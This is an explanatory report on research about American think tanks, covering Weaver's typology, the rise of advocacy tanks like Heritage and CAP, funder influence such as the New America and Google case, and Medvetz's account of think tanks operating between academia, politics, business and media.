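# Research on advocacy think tanks and what it predicts for AI governance institutes

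## Think tanks and the three models scholars distinguish

A think tank is an organization that studies public policy and tries to get its findings used. Three American ones come up constantly in the literature: the Brookings Institution, which opened in Washington in 1916; the RAND Corporation, which began as a research contractor to the military after the Second World War; and the Heritage Foundation, which conservatives founded in 1973 as a counterweight to Brookings. Such organizations publish books and briefs, run seminars, testify before Congress, write for newspapers and supply staff to new administrations. In *Think Tanks, Public Policy, and the Politics of Expertise* (2004), the political scientist Andrew Rich counted fewer than 70 think tanks in the United States in 1970 and more than 300 by the turn of the century.

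During the Second World War, Americans used "think tank" for the secure settings where military and civilian experts drew up invasion plans, as Kent Weaver and James McGann recount in *Think Tanks and Civil Societies* (2000). After the war they applied the term to RAND and similar contractors, then in the 1960s to institutes of international relations, and by the 1970s to groups working on economic and social questions. Brookings had existed for decades before anyone called it a think tank, which is why the sociologist Thomas Medvetz calls the label anachronistic in *Hybrid Intellectuals*.

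### Why scholars disagree about the definition

Rich defines think tanks strictly, as independent nonprofits that are not based on any interest group and that rely mainly on expertise and ideas to win support and influence policy. This excludes the Congressional Research Service, which belongs to Congress, the policy institute of AARP, the lobby for older Americans, and every research center at a university. The main directory Rich used listed 1,212 "think tank–like organizations" in 1996. He removed all 625 that were affiliated with universities, plus a good many others, and ended up with 306. McGann (2005), in *Think Tanks and Policy Advice in The US*, put the American total at well over 1,500, around half of them at universities. Much of the gap between 306 and 1,500 comes from the definition rather than from growth.

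Most of the difficulty in defining a think tank comes from the word "independent". German and Dutch think tanks often have close ties to political parties, and in some countries think tanks legally need a ministry's sponsorship to exist. In the United States, contractors funded almost entirely by the government are accepted as think tanks. Weaver and McGann therefore require only "significant autonomy" from government, firms, interest groups and parties, and treat autonomy as a matter of degree. McGann (2016), in *Think Tanks and Governance in the United States*, uses a broader definition that includes organizations affiliated with a party, a university or a government, as long as they are permanent bodies and not temporary commissions.

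More recent critics also find the strict definition too narrow. In *Re-Thinking Think Tanks*, Wellstead and Howlett (2021) object that Rich never makes clear what "independent" means in practice, and that he leaves out government policy labs and industry-sponsored institutes, where they see much of the recent growth. But a loose definition also causes problems. In *Think tanks and policy-making*, Pautz (2020) points out that some groups call themselves think tanks to make their lobbying look impartial. Pautz also describes scholars who define think tanks by their activities instead of their organizational form. One of them, Carola Westermeier, treats the Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks, as a think tank because it produced proposals and built consensus after the 2008 financial crisis. Medvetz doubts that any fixed definition will work.

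From here on, this report uses "think tank" fairly broadly to mean an organization, separate from university teaching, whose main work is producing and promoting research and advice on public policy. The definition includes policy institutes housed at universities, which Rich would exclude, and this matters because some AI governance institutes are inside universities. It excludes lobbying firms and interest groups, for which research is secondary. Organizations do not have to be independent to qualify, so independence has to be assessed for each one.

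### Weaver's three models

Most later work starts from the typology in Weaver's *The Changing World of Think Tanks* (1989), which he published while on the staff of Brookings. He distinguished the "university without students", the contract researcher and the advocacy tank. The table follows the version in McGann's 2016 chapter, which McGann presents as one he and Weaver share.

| | University without students | Contract researcher | Advocacy tank |
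|---|---|---|---|
| Typical staff | Academics with strong credentials and muted ideology | Much the same | People with political or ideological credentials, often from government, parties or interest groups |
| Main funders | Foundations, corporations, individuals | Government agencies | Foundations, corporations, individuals, often with a stake in the cause |
| Who sets the agenda | Researchers and foundations | The contracting agency | The organization's leaders |
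| Product | Books, monographs, journal articles | Reports to the client | Short papers on current issues |
| Claim to be believed | Scholarly objectivity | Neutral technical analysis | Consistent principles, argued in usable form |
| Standard example | Brookings | RAND | Heritage |

The advocacy tank's basis for credibility is inferred from how such organizations work, but McGann states explicitly that the other two kinds of think tank use rigorous social science so that a broad audience will see their research as objective.

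Unlike researchers at a real university, those at a university without students choose subjects because they want to change policy, usually over the long run. They also promote their books harder than a university would find comfortable, a point McGann takes from Christopher DeMuth, a former president of the American Enterprise Institute. Contract research organizations hire the same kind of people and use the same methods, but a government agency sets the questions. In McGann's 2005 account, the agency usually owns the findings too, and the public sees them only if the agency agrees.

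Advocacy tanks, as Weaver describes them, "synthesize and put a distinctive 'spin' on existing research" and combine it with "aggressive salesmanship". They see their job as winning a war of ideas, and their money comes disproportionately from sources with particular interests. Corporations often fund the conservative ones and labor unions the liberal ones. McGann thinks this model is better placed to influence policy than one that relies on academic papers, because legislators have no time for long books full of jargon. His explanation is plausible, but he offers no measurement of the effect.

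An advocacy tank can be ideological without being partisan in the legal sense. The political scientist Donald Abelson drew this distinction in an interview with Till Bruckner. Most American think tanks are tax-exempt charities, so they can hold any ideology but cannot legally support candidates or parties openly. Heritage and the Center for American Progress, a think tank on the left, got around the restriction by setting up sister organizations that are free to campaign.

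### The tension inside each model

Weaver's main argument is that none of the three models is comfortable. Each one promises two things that pull against each other.

A university without students has to balance scholarly completeness against usefulness, because academics want to keep their caveats and policymakers want brief, clear findings. Rich quotes Weaver on a running joke among Brookings scholars that their books were "written for policymakers and read by college students".

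Contract researchers can more easily produce relevant work because the client specifies the question. The danger is that the client also wants a particular answer, and this danger grows when one client provides most of the funding. McGann gives the example of a 1995 study that the US Agency for International Development sponsored, in which an American and a South African think tank examined how the agency's programs had affected civil society in South Africa after apartheid. The researchers concluded, among other things, that the programs deferred too often to the ruling African National Congress and so stunted civil society. The agency refused to release the study until that conclusion was removed, and readers of the published version would have had no way of knowing about the change.

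An advocacy think tank has to stay true to its values, which its supporters expect, and also appear to have weighed the evidence, which everyone else wants. If people outside its base conclude that the values came first and the analysis afterwards, much of the intended audience may ignore the message.

An institute could combine the models, using scholarly books for reputation, contracts for steady income and access, and short briefs for impact. Weaver warns that mixing can also be difficult, because managers are looking for a niche in a crowded market while their staff may resist "external direction of any sort". The reward systems that McGann lists in his 2005 report suggest a further reason. An academic think tank rewards people as a university does, for books and articles. A contract researcher's rewards and schedules depend on the contract. An advocacy tank rewards people for advancing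 the cause, and may apply a litmus test where the others would look at a publication record. An institute that combines all three still has to decide whom to hire and promote, and a scholar who spends four years on a monograph will rate poorly by standards designed for briefs.

An agency that hires an institute for its neutrality also has reason to worry if it is campaigning on the same question. Years later, Weaver made a related point in his endorsement of Rich's book, writing that efforts to make policy ideas more timely and visible "frequently come at a cost in terms of credibility".

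In practice, think tanks mix the models. McGann's 2016 chapter describes hybrids as the most recent trend and acknowledges that most think tanks do not fit neatly into any one category. Rich gives the example of Heritage and Brookings, which both published policy briefs on welfare and marriage and held public briefings and press events before Congress took up the renewal of the 1996 welfare reform in 2002. It would be hard to tell from that output alone which of the two was the university without students.

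### What later scholars added

McGann's 2005 report distinguishes five types of think tank, compared with Weaver's three. It splits the academic model into diversified institutes, such as Brookings, and specialized ones, such as the National Bureau of Economic Research. It also separates advocacy tanks from "policy enterprises", which are run like newspapers, with tight deadlines and heavy marketing. It classes Heritage as a policy enterprise and the libertarian Cato Institute as an advocacy tank. By 2016 McGann was again using Heritage as an example of an advocacy-oriented think tank, so the difference between packaging ideas and promoting a cause seems slight. The 2016 chapter also includes party think tanks, such as Germany's Konrad Adenauer Foundation, whose agenda follows a party platform.

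Abelson and others added the vanity or legacy tank, which a former president or other prominent figure sets up to leave a lasting mark on policy. Wellstead and Howlett credit him with three more types: policy clubs, government councils and "think-and-do tanks". The last is Diane Stone's term for organizations that combine research with advocacy, technical assistance and training.

The additions refine Weaver's typology without replacing it. A more serious objection is that the typology encourages people to sort expertise into neutral and partisan when, as Pautz argues, no policy knowledge is free of values. This is a fair warning about how people use the typology. But Weaver's types describe how an organization hires, raises money and presents itself. They don't measure the quality of a given study, and a Heritage brief can be right about something that a Brookings book gets wrong.

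Weaver's types also differ from the roles for individual experts in Roger Pielke's *The Honest Broker* (2007). An honest broker sets out the range of policy options, while an issue advocate argues for one of them. An advocacy tank can employ an honest broker, and a university without students can employ an issue advocate, so readers can't infer an author's role from the type of organization alone.

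### Credibility and influence

In this report, credibility means how much a given audience believes a source's research, and influence means an effect on what policymakers discuss, cite or do.

Think tanks need credibility more than most groups that deal with Congress. AARP can publish research, but its influence comes mainly from the millions of older Americans it represents. Rich argues that think tanks have no such group of voters behind them, so they depend on whether people believe their work. He finds that even openly ideological think tanks try to appear independent of any narrow group of supporters.

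A think tank's credibility depends heavily on who is judging it. Andrea Baertl's *De-constructing credibility* (On Think Tanks, 2018) starts from psychological research of the 1950s, which treated credibility as how believable a receiver finds a communicator, based on the communicator's expertise and trustworthiness. On Baertl's account, each person has an idea of what a credible organization looks like and compares a think tank with it. The same institute can therefore be credible to one audience but not to another. It can also gain or lose credibility because the political context changes, even if its research stays the same.

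Baertl lists nine factors people consider when judging a think tank's credibility: networks, past impact, intellectual independence, transparency, credentials, communications and visibility, research quality, ideology and values, and the current context. Research quality is the foundation, but it is not sufficient on its own, and sometimes a single factor decides the matter. Baertl drew the list from a review of existing literature and left testing it to later work, so the factors are plausible but unweighted. If people believe a think tank partly because policymakers have listened to it before, then influence can produce credibility, just as credibility can produce influence.

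Still, a think tank can have influence without broad credibility, as two tributes that Rich sets side by side illustrate. In 1966 President Lyndon Johnson praised Brookings for "painstaking research" and "objective writing". In 1994 Newt Gingrich, about to become the Republican Speaker of the House, praised Heritage for its "tremendous impact" in the war of ideas. Heritage could have that impact even if every Democrat in Congress distrusted its numbers, because once the House leadership takes up a Heritage proposal, its opponents have to debate it.

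## How donors and Congress drove the growth of advocacy tanks after 1970

When the Heritage Foundation opened in 1973, most American think tanks still kept out of political fights. Two decades later, think tanks with an openly conservative or liberal agenda outnumbered all the others in Washington. Scholars have documented this growth fairly carefully, but its causes are harder to establish because think tanks' funding, audience and competition all changed at around the same time.

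### How the mix changed

As the number of think tanks grew from fewer than 70 to more than 300, by Rich's count, the kind of think tank being founded also changed. Rich (2005) reports in *War of Ideas* that more than half of the newcomers were identifiably ideological and that two-thirds of those were conservative, which mostly meant that they favored limited government and free markets. Of about 230 new think tanks in thirty years, then, roughly 80 were conservative.

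Rich classified think tanks by looking for key words in their mission statements. Gilroy (2012) repeated the exercise for Washington in a master's thesis, *Have Think Tanks in Washington D.C. Become Politicized?* An organization was classed as conservative if its mission statement referred to free markets, limited government or individual liberty, and as liberal if it referred to social justice or to government programs against inequality. All others were classed as "centrist or no identifiable ideology". The method is easy to repeat. Gilroy could reconstruct Rich's label for 64 of the Washington think tanks and disagreed with only five.

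But this method measures how organizations describe themselves. A think tank that expects to gain from looking neutral can write a neutral mission statement, so the method probably undercounts the ideological ones. It also detects only the ordinary American left and right. Andrew Carnegie gave $10 million in 1910 to set up the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, whose purpose was to hasten the abolition of war. That is a very ambitious cause but not a partisan one, and Gilroy counts the endowment among the think tanks with no identifiable ideology.

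Survivorship bias may also make the growth look steeper than it was. Rich's charts show when the think tanks that existed in the 1990s were formed, so they omit any that opened and closed earlier. Gilroy looked for closures and found only twelve among 276 organizations, ten of them mergers. This is mildly reassuring, although Gilroy concedes that directories are better at recording think tanks that last.

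Gilroy's counts for Washington show the shift more precisely than Rich's national ones:

| Year | Think tanks in Washington | Centrist or no identifiable ideology | Conservative or liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 53 | 35 (66%) | 18 (34%) |
| 1982 | 115 | 55 (48%) | 60 (52%) |
| 2010 | 264 | 110 (42%) | 154 (58%) |

Of the 154 ideological think tanks in 2010, 104 were conservative and 50 liberal. But the older kind, with no identifiable ideology, tripled in number and kept most of the money. Rich puts 1996 spending at about $319 million for these think tanks, $156 million for conservative ones and $48 million for liberal ones.

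According to Gilroy, the number of think tanks in Washington grew fivefold from 1970, while the number of registered American nonprofits of every kind rose more than eightfold between the mid-1960s and 2010. This general growth may be enough to explain why there were more think tanks, but it doesn't explain why so many of the new ones were advocacy tanks.

### The founding of Heritage

In 1971 Congress was deciding whether to keep funding the supersonic transport, a planned American airliner that would fly faster than sound. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), which New York businessmen and pro-market academics had founded in 1938 to defend free enterprise, wrote a study of the plane's benefits and drawbacks. The study reached congressional offices a few days after the Senate had voted 51 to 46 against the funding.

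Paul Weyrich, an aide to the Republican senator Gordon Allott, thought the study would have been useful and telephoned AEI's president, William Baroody, to ask why it had come so late. Baroody replied that AEI "didn't want to try to affect the outcome of the vote". *Devaluing the Think Tank* (Troy 2012) takes this exchange from a book by Lee Edwards, a Heritage fellow. In *Policy Influence*, a chapter of Rich's 2004 book, Weyrich and his friend Edwin Feulner, another congressional aide, instead learned from a contact at AEI that the institute had delayed the study on purpose. Both versions give the same motive. The two aides were understandably annoyed, because the vote would have gone the other way if three senators had switched sides.

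AEI was a tax-exempt charity, and Congress had recently investigated Baroody's part in Barry Goldwater's 1964 presidential campaign. Rich thinks AEI's nervousness was probably justified. Troy adds that most think tanks of the period chose to stay further from advocacy than the tax code required.

Weyrich and Feulner concluded that research loses most of its value to a Senate office on the day of a vote, so an organization that wants senators to use its work has to follow the congressional calendar. They also wanted research that an ally could use as it stands, because a study that sets out benefits and drawbacks leaves an aide to build the argument. Feulner later told Rich that conservatives needed staff help inside Congress and also "something on the outside to promote ideas". With encouragement from Lyn Nofziger, who worked in Richard Nixon's White House, they opened Heritage two years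 after the vote.

In 1996 Herb Berkowitz, Heritage's head of communications, told Rich that printing a study left the job "only half done", because Heritage still had to sell it to the media. Consistent with this, Heritage spent 20 percent of its $33 million budget on public and government affairs in 2002, while Brookings spent 3 percent of its $39 million on communications in 2004. Rich warns that the two categories don't match exactly, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it.

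The story has become a founding legend, and it probably makes the idea look more sudden than it was. The American Prospect recounts that Weyrich got an accidental invitation to a meeting of liberal strategists in 1969 and left it awed. So he had already seen what the other side could organize. The study's late arrival can explain why Heritage took the form it did, but two frustrated aides could not have produced a hundred conservative think tanks without money and an audience.

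### Why other think tanks followed

Before the 1970s, many conservative foundations disliked the federal government so much that they refused to fund anything connected with Washington. Rich argues that the growth of regulation in the late 1960s changed their minds. A small group of them, including the Bradley, Smith Richardson and Sarah Scaife foundations, became the main backers of the new conservative think tanks. Philanthropy Roundtable's *The Next Generation*, which gives the conservative donors' own view, credits them with investing patiently in institutions that might take a decade or more to mature.

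The older foundations were leaving politics at the same time. Many had invested in President Johnson's Great Society programs and felt let down by them. The falling stock market of the 1970s reduced the largest endowments by hundreds of millions of dollars. Congress had also investigated the Ford Foundation and others for their political activities and tightened the rules in the Tax Reform Act of 1969. Ford, the main supporter of Brookings for decades, cut much of its core funding for think tanks in the 1970s and 1980s.

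Some of those who stayed did not know how to react to the newcomers. In a foreword to *Moving a Public Policy Agenda*, a report by NCRP, a group that monitors foundations, the historian James A. Smith recalls one older foundation in the early 1980s. Its board and staff ranged from old New Dealers to neoconservatives, and all of them assumed that serious research could improve policy. They "simply did not know what to make of" organizations that promoted their ideas so aggressively.

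Rich checked the foundations' 2002 accounts and found that liberals had outspent conservatives, the opposite of what liberals often concluded. The dollar amounts below are Rich's, and the last column is derived from them. The MacArthur Foundation is in both of the first two groups.

| Foundations | Assets, 2002 | Grants to policy institutes | Grants as a share of assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 largest in the country | $118.7 billion | $136.5 million | 0.1% |
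| 12 progressive | $11.5 billion | $38.0 million | 0.3% |
| 12 conservative | $1.7 billion | $29.4 million | 1.7% |

The conservative foundations gave the least money, but think tanks were at or near the top of their priorities. Rich concludes that the conservative foundations won because of how they spent their money. That is a reasonable reading of 2002, by which time the older foundations had returned, but it doesn't establish what happened in the 1970s, when those older foundations were withdrawing and conservative money may well have mattered more.

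Some advocacy tanks also rely less on foundations than is usually assumed. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Conservative Think Tanks Gain Influence and Reshape Social Issues Debate, Report Says* notes that Heritage got only a fifth of its 1996 budget from foundations, although the share reached 70 percent at other institutes. Heritage had built a large base of individual donors through direct mail, a political campaign method that most think tanks did not use. Troy points out that such donors want to see results in Washington, so small gifts can push a think tank towards visible advocacy just as large ones can.

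Demand for think tanks' work came from Congress. Gilroy emphasizes the looseness of American parties. An outside organization can approach any of the 535 members of Congress, each of whom has a staff. University researchers rarely compete for this audience because, as Rich observes, academic journals reward work on disciplinary debates over work on current congressional business. Think tanks filled the gap. While Congress was preparing to renew the welfare law in early 2002, the *Washington Post* referred to four think tanks twelve times on the subject, and to Harvard, Princeton, Berkeley and Wisconsin twice between them. Rich calls this a crude indicator, and it measures press attention rather than use by legislators.

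More recent data suggest that congressional offices look for material from their own side. Kim, Furnas and Wang (2026), in *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States*, traced citations among about two million policy documents from 1998 to 2021. Congressional committees cited left-leaning think tanks more when Democrats controlled the chamber and right-leaning ones more when Republicans did, and the pattern was clearest in the House. Posner and Conlan, in *The Politics of Expertise*, expect polarized politicians to value analysis at least as much for the ammunition it provides as for any new ideas. But nobody seems to have measured what congressional offices wanted in the 1970s, so the claim that their demand caused the early growth rests mainly on the recollections of people like Weyrich.

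As think tanks multiplied, they had to compete for attention. Rich notes in *Think Tanks, Experts, and American Politics*, the final chapter of his book, that only one had a name beginning with "Center" in the 1960s, but 28 did by the late 1990s, including the Center for Defense Information and the Center for Defense of Free Enterprise. Being in Washington helped, since Rich and Weaver found that institutes based there received between 69 and 86 percent of the think-tank mentions in the national newspapers they examined, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Wonk If You Love Policy*. Gilroy calculated that the average Washington think tank is 1.8 miles from the Capitol. Cable television then rewarded speed. Troy says that scholars at many think tanks began to write with television producers in mind, and producers have little use for complicated studies with cautious conclusions.

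Both parties then imitated their rivals' think tanks after losing elections, a pattern Troy sums up as "lose an election, gain a think tank". Moderate Democrats who had watched their party lose the presidency in 1980 and 1984 formed the Democratic Leadership Council, which set up the Progressive Policy Institute in 1989 to supply its politicians with ideas. After the 2000 election Democrats again decided that they were losing the argument, and in 2003 John Podesta, Bill Clinton's former chief of staff, founded the Center for American Progress (CAP) roughly on the Heritage model, though it went further than Heritage. By 2008 CAP was putting about 40 percent of its resources into communication and outreach, and its communications chief said of other think tanks, "Others strive to be objective, we don't." Republicans copied CAP after they lost the 2008 election.

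Election defeats also supply advocacy tanks with staff. Officials who lose their posts want to stay in Washington until their party returns to power, and the established institutes can hire only some of them. Conservative tanks could also draw on scholars who felt unwelcome at universities. This may explain part of the conservative lead better than money does, since Democratic experts could more easily go back to teaching.

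### How funding shapes research without an order

Troy, who has held fellowships or affiliations at AEI, Heritage and several other institutes, says that research a donor has literally "bought and paid for" is rare. But donors can change what gets written without giving instructions.

Donors can tilt the overall body of research towards their interests simply by choosing whom to fund, even if each study is sincere. The Nation's *$1 Billion for Conservative Ideas* describes Wall Street firms in the 1990s giving several million dollars to the Cato Institute and other supporters of Social Security privatization, and telecommunications companies giving to groups that campaigned for the 1996 Telecommunications Act. A Cato analyst who already favored privatization didn't need to change what they wrote. But the money paid for more analysts with that view and more copies of their papers, so congressional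 offices would encounter the argument more often.

Foundations that want neutrality also choose applicants on that basis. A research director at a new progressive think tank complained to Rich that liberal foundations would support only applicants who called themselves unbiased, while conservative foundations wanted applicants who would fight for the cause. If that is right, some researchers with strong liberal views learned to describe themselves as neutral, which is one more reason to be careful with counts based on mission statements.

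The form of a grant matters too. General support pays for salaries and rent and lets an organization decide what to study, while a project grant pays for one specified piece of work. In 2000 the broadly progressive Mott Foundation gave policy institutes $7.45 million and the conservative Bradley Foundation gave them $6.53 million. About $3.8 million of Bradley's money was general support, compared with $460,000 of Mott's. James Piereson, who ran the conservative John M. Olin Foundation, told Rich that liberal foundations "support projects but not institutions".

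A conservative think tank with general support could move staff from environmental regulation to Social Security as soon as Congress shifted its attention. A think tank that relied on project grants had to finish the work it had promised, usually within a single field, because its funders organized themselves by field. It also had to keep applying for grants, so funders' interests shaped the question, scope and deadline before the research began. Troy cites McGann's finding that the move to short-term funding increased donors' influence on both the design and the outcomes of research.

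An advocacy tank with general support may therefore have more freedom in any one study than a neutral institute that depends on project funding. That freedom is limited, because the donor chose the tank for views they already shared and can stop paying if they no longer agree.

Self-censorship is harder to observe, because a researcher who expects a paper to upset the boss or a major donor may never write it, which leaves no rejected draft as evidence. Troy cites Michael Cohen of the American Security Project, who noticed in 2011 that a CAP blog had not run a story on the war in Afghanistan for five months. CAP had often criticized the war under George W. Bush, and Barack Obama had more or less continued Bush's policies. The silence suggests self-censorship, but the pressure would have come from loyalty to a president rather than from a donor. The editors may instead have dropped the subject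 because readers had lost interest, and this one example isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### New America and Google

A 2017 dispute at New America shows how hard it is to tell these influences apart from ordinary management. New America is a left-leaning think tank that works on policy for the digital age, and Google and its former chief executive, Eric Schmidt, were among its biggest funders. Barry Lynn, who ran its program on monopolies and how to fight them, publicly criticized Google as a monopoly.

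In August 2017 New America's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, closed Lynn's program. Lynn said the criticism of Google was the reason. New America said Google had nothing to do with it and the problem was Lynn's working relationships with colleagues. A spokesman added that New America would have "categorically refused" if any funder had suggested firing a staff member. An NPR report carried by the Boston broadcaster GBH the following month gives both accounts. Lynn's team continued as a separate organization, the Open Markets Institute.

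Lynn's program had been making the criticism from inside New America, so Google's money had not prevented it. Lynn's explanation also doesn't require an order from Google, because Slaughter could have worried about the funding without hearing from the company. But the denial, as GBH reports it, deals mainly with orders. A promise to refuse a funder's request doesn't cover a manager who anticipates the request and acts first.

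New America's account could still be true. Organizations do part with people who get on badly with their colleagues, and an outsider who knows only that Google paid and that Lynn left can't tell why he left. The funding did harm either way, because it made the innocent explanation hard to believe. Whatever Slaughter's reasons were, other researchers at New America could also have concluded that some subjects weren't safe. Zephyr Teachout, who resigned as a fellow to chair the new institute's board, thought it common sense that large companies in this position would have a bad influence.

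Such cases may become more common as funding changes. The GBH report describes a move from broad grants by foundations and publicity-shy millionaires to gifts from business people, many of them in technology, for a particular program, expert or project. The political scientist Daniel Drezner says that both these donors and the traditional foundations have become "very much obsessed with impact". Arthur Brooks, then AEI's president, said in 2015 that think-tank presidents spend three-quarters of their time raising funds. A president who talks to donors that often doesn't need a formal complaint to know what they would dislike.

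### Troy's case that politics devalues think tanks

Troy, a former deputy secretary of health and human services, believes that politicization has damaged the whole industry, including the institutes that stayed out of it. As think tanks multiply, each has to stand out, which is easy to do with a sharper ideology. Donors who don't get results can take their money elsewhere, so managers put more effort into the message. Politicians come to expect advocacy from anyone who works at a think tank, and they discount even careful research. AEI's Karlyn Bowman compared the result to "paper money in Weimar", which lost its value because there was so much of it.

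Troy's main figures concern scholars' qualifications. In a sample of think tanks founded before 1960, 53 percent of scholars held a PhD, compared with 23 percent at those founded between 1960 and 1980 and 13 percent at those founded later. This is good evidence that the newer organizations hire differently, but it doesn't show that the older ones got worse, because the figures compare think tanks of different ages at one point in time. He also admits that people without doctorates can do high-level policy work.

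Rich partly supports Troy on influence. He found little sign that think tanks' overall influence grew in proportion to their numbers. But crowding alone would produce the same result. If Congress has a fixed amount of time for outside research, four times as many think tanks will each get less of it, even if everyone trusts them as much as before. Congressional staff and journalists also did not discount all think tanks equally. When Rich surveyed them in 1997, well into the period that Troy complains about, they still ranked Brookings first for credibility.

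Kim and colleagues provide a better test, with mixed results. When government bodies cited outside policy documents that drew on scientific research, those documents came from think tanks more often than from other government bodies or international organizations. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that think tank research had become worthless. But think tanks cited their own ideological camp about five times as often as the opposing one, and the separation grew over the period, mainly because left-leaning think tanks increasingly cited one another. This looks much like the echo chamber Troy describes. Documents that cited scientific work were less segregated, although this may be because less partisan authors are more likely to cite science. The data also begin in 1998, so they can't show how much had changed since the 1960s.

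Neera Tanden, who took over CAP from Podesta, disputed Troy's premise at an event he hosted. Pacific Standard's *Think Tanks Are Nonpartisan?* reports that Tanden insisted CAP was ideological, not partisan. The distinction is sound in principle but hard to apply when almost every liberal is a Democrat and almost every conservative a Republican. Afghanistan was one of the few issues on which ideology and party loyalty could conflict, because a think tank with a settled objection to the war had as much reason to criticize Obama as Bush. If Cohen was right about why the blog went quiet, CAP put party ahead of ideology.

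### Whether there was ever a neutral age

An essay on the On Think Tanks website describes a decline from an earlier period, when the wealthy patrons of the first institutes only advised on their broad direction. Rich's history partly supports this account. The industrialists who backed the first think tanks discouraged them from promoting themselves and wanted them to be credible without being ideological.

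But the industrialists also had their own interests. Gilroy notes that rapid industrial growth had brought poverty and inequality, and that businessmen wanted to avoid popular unrest that might threaten their success. Expert administration was safer for them than mass politics. The charter of the Institute for Government Research, which later became part of Brookings, called for an agency "dependent neither upon politics nor upon an average public intelligence". A researcher there could analyze a budget fairly and still promote a particular view of who should govern.

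Conservatives had a different complaint, that the supposedly neutral institutes represented a left-leaning consensus. AEI's founders thought so by the late 1930s, and sixty years later Piereson told Rich that most of the "disinterested" experts had been biased toward government action. Brookings's record doesn't fit either complaint neatly. Some of its scholars helped design the Franklin Roosevelt administration's early economic program, while its president, Harold Moulton, was a leading opponent of the New Deal.

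Some think tanks openly took sides long before Heritage did. Gilroy finds a handful of ideological think tanks in Washington before 1943, most of them liberal. One, the Century Foundation, argued for government action against inequality and declared itself "not neutral". Heritage differed from these earlier groups in its timing and salesmanship.

Troy accepts most of this. He writes that the original model was supposed to be objective but "very often was nothing of the sort," and that the early institutes could look objective only because the Washington elite shared their assumptions. He thinks their original research was valuable because it widened the range of options that politicians considered. This is a more modest claim, and he doesn't measure the effect.

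If early think tanks owed part of their credibility to an elite that already agreed with them, they would have lost some of it when that elite split, even if Heritage had never opened. This possibility weakens the case that advocacy caused the loss of trust. A new institute that hired only PhDs and spent nothing on publicity would still be writing for Democrats and Republicans who disagree about what the government is for.

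## Think tanks between academia, politics, business and the media

A think tank has to satisfy a divided Congress, but it also needs donors, reporters and at least a few scholars to take it seriously, and these groups want different things. Thomas Medvetz built a theory around this problem, first in *Hybrid Intellectuals*, a 2006 working paper, and later in his book *Think Tanks in America* (2012). While Weaver had asked what kinds of think tank there are, Medvetz asks how any organization manages to operate between universities, politicians, businesses and newspapers, and what happens to other experts when it succeeds.

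### Fields and capital

Medvetz takes his main terms from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. A field is an area of social life with its own rules of competition. Professors, for example, compete for the respect of other professors, and politicians compete for votes and office. Medvetz compares a field to a magnetic field, which pulls on whatever enters it, and to a battlefield, where people fight over positions.

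Capital is whatever gives people an advantage in a field, and it is also what they compete for there. It includes money, but Bourdieu also counted education, which a degree certifies. The value of each kind of capital depends on the field. A doctorate may decide who gets a job in a history department, but it matters little to an editor who needs a clear quotation on deadline.

Think tanks get credentials and a reputation for rigor from academia, access to officials from politics, publicity from the media, and money from the field Medvetz calls business, although much of that money comes from foundations and individuals. Of 25 major think tanks he examined for 2003, 20 relied mainly on donations, three on government grants and contracts, and two on their own income, such as investment returns.

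Access, publicity and money tend to reinforce one another. Reporters want to interview a fellow who knows senators, interviews impress donors, and donations pay for more fellows. Academic standing is harder to combine with the other three. *Received wisdom* (2014), the Columbia Journalism Review's review of Medvetz's book, quotes him as saying that demonstrating intellectual autonomy conflicts with every other form of credibility, because it requires distance from commerce and politics and some indifference to publicity.

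Too much of one kind of capital can therefore make a think tank lose the others. Gonzalez Hernando and Williams, who use Medvetz's framework, give the example of heavy corporate funding, which can weaken an organization's standing with people outside business. Medvetz warns that anyone who moves too close to one field risks being "drawn off the edge". A think tank with only political access competes with lobbyists, who usually have more of it, while one with only academic standing competes with universities.

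### A slow study or a fast brief

Suppose a housing institute can fund only one project, and a Senate committee will start rewriting the rules for rent vouchers in ten weeks. The institute could follow 2,000 tenants for three years and send the results to a journal, or its staff could spend a month summarizing existing research in a six-page brief that recommends larger vouchers.

| Field | Three-year study | Six-page brief |
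|---|---|---|
| Academia | Gains standing if the paper passes peer review | Gains almost nothing, and loses some standing if the brief drops important caveats |
| Politics | Misses this bill, but may help with the next one | Gains contacts on the committee and perhaps an invitation to testify, but may annoy opponents of larger vouchers |
| Business | Needs a donor who will wait three years | Gives donors something to see this year |
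| Media | Gets one round of coverage, if the result is striking | Gets quoted while the bill is in the news |

Suppose an institute can give a legislative committee either a six-page brief arguing for larger housing vouchers or a long study. The brief would help the institute more in politics, business and the media, at least this year, while the study would help it more in academia. But the committee's staff call the institute because they think scholars work there, and the brief does nothing to support that impression, since a landlords' association could have supplied the same argument. After ten years of writing briefs, the institute would have excellent contacts, but people would have less and less reason to prefer it to a lobbyist. Writing long studies instead would earn it a good reputation among professors, but it might run out of money before the ten years were up.

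The institute could try to do both by publishing early results from the tenant study as a brief. Its researchers would then have publicly recommended larger vouchers before they knew the study's final results. Scholars might distrust the final paper, and donors who liked the brief might dislike the results.

### Medvetz's evidence and the four roles

Medvetz interviewed 45 people, including think tank managers and researchers, congressional staff, reporters and foundation administrators. He also read records from fifteen archive collections and built a database of the education and careers of 1,011 experts at just over twenty major think tanks.

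About 51 percent of the think tank experts whose education could be traced had a doctorate. About 62 percent had a doctorate or a first professional degree, compared with 93.5 percent of full-time university faculty in the social sciences. Think tanks with more doctorates were not clearly more successful. Heritage was in the bottom third for doctorates, although people most often judged it the dominant think tank in Washington.

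The career data fit well with the idea that think tanks sit between the four fields. About 57 percent of the experts had worked in at least two of them, and only 13 percent had worked only in academia. Even at Brookings, the largest group had worked in both universities and government. The largest group at Heritage had worked only in government, and the largest at Cato only in business. Many experts at the New America Foundation were former journalists.

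In the interviews, experts described their work by borrowing from four other occupations:

- **Scholar.** Think tanks call their staff "fellows" and "scholars", whatever their qualifications, and some have endowed chairs like those of a university.
- **Political aide.** An expert has to know who sits on which committee and when it will act. William Galston, who had worked at several think tanks, said that a useful study two years after Congress has renewed a law is "of no earthly use".
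- **Entrepreneur.** Clyde Prestowitz, who founded the Economic Strategy Institute, said an expert needs the salesman's ability to "ask for the order", which might be a donation or a bill.
- **Media specialist.** Mark Agrast of the Center for American Progress described reports of under ten pages, one-page talking points and columns of 750 words.

Think tanks took on their media role most recently. In 1973 public television invited Stephen Hess, a Brookings fellow, to comment on the Watergate hearings, and his boss disapproved, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Brookings later hired a public-relations specialist and told its researchers to write for newspapers.

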